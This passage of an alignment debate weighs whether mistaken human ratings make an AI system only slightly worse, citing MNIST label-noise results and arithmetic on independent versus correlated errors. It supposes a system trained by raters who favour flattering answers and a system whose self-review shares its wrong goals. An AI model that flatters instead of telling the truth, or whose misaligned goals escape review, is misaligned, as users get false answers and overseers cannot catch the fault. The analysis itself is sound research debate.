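One reply to such worries is that a few mistaken human ratings should make an AI system slightly worse, not disastrous, if networks can learn from much noisier labels. Networks trained on MNIST with twenty random labels added for every correct one still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly. Of every 21 labels, about three named the right digit and about two named each of the others, so the right answer was still the most common.

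The reply works only if the mistakes are random. If raters consistently prefer a flattering answer to a true one, the wrong answer is the most common label and the network learns it. An accuracy of 90% is far too low for a system that acts many times without correction, since it would complete 50 steps without an error only about once in 200 attempts. Even one catastrophic decision in 10 billion, alyssavance's figure for drivers, would mean a catastrophe about every ten days for a system that made a billion decisions a day.

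Those calculations assume that errors are independent and that nothing catches them. A system that reviewed its own decisions might detect one that differed sharply from the rest and check it for a mistake. Its errors would then depend mostly on whether its settled goals were right. If there were a 1% chance that those goals were wrong, the chance of disaster from that cause would stay near 1% however often the system acted. An independent 1% risk per action, by contrast, would make disaster almost certain within 1,000 actions. But if the goals were wrong, the review would rely on them too, and so would every copy of the system.

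The pessimistic argument therefore holds only if some failures are irreversible and AI systems are used or optimised enough to reach them. The optimistic one depends on training errors mostly cancelling out, or on checks catching the rest in time. MNIST supports the claim that rare errors persist despite a high average score, but it involves no irreversible outcomes and no goals that a network could get wrong. Misreading a 7 shows a lack of skill, whereas alyssavance, in her reply to gwern, treats misalignment as something other than error. Her argument extends from digit errors to misalignment only if AI systems learn goals much as they learn digits, with rare exceptions that ordinary tests miss.
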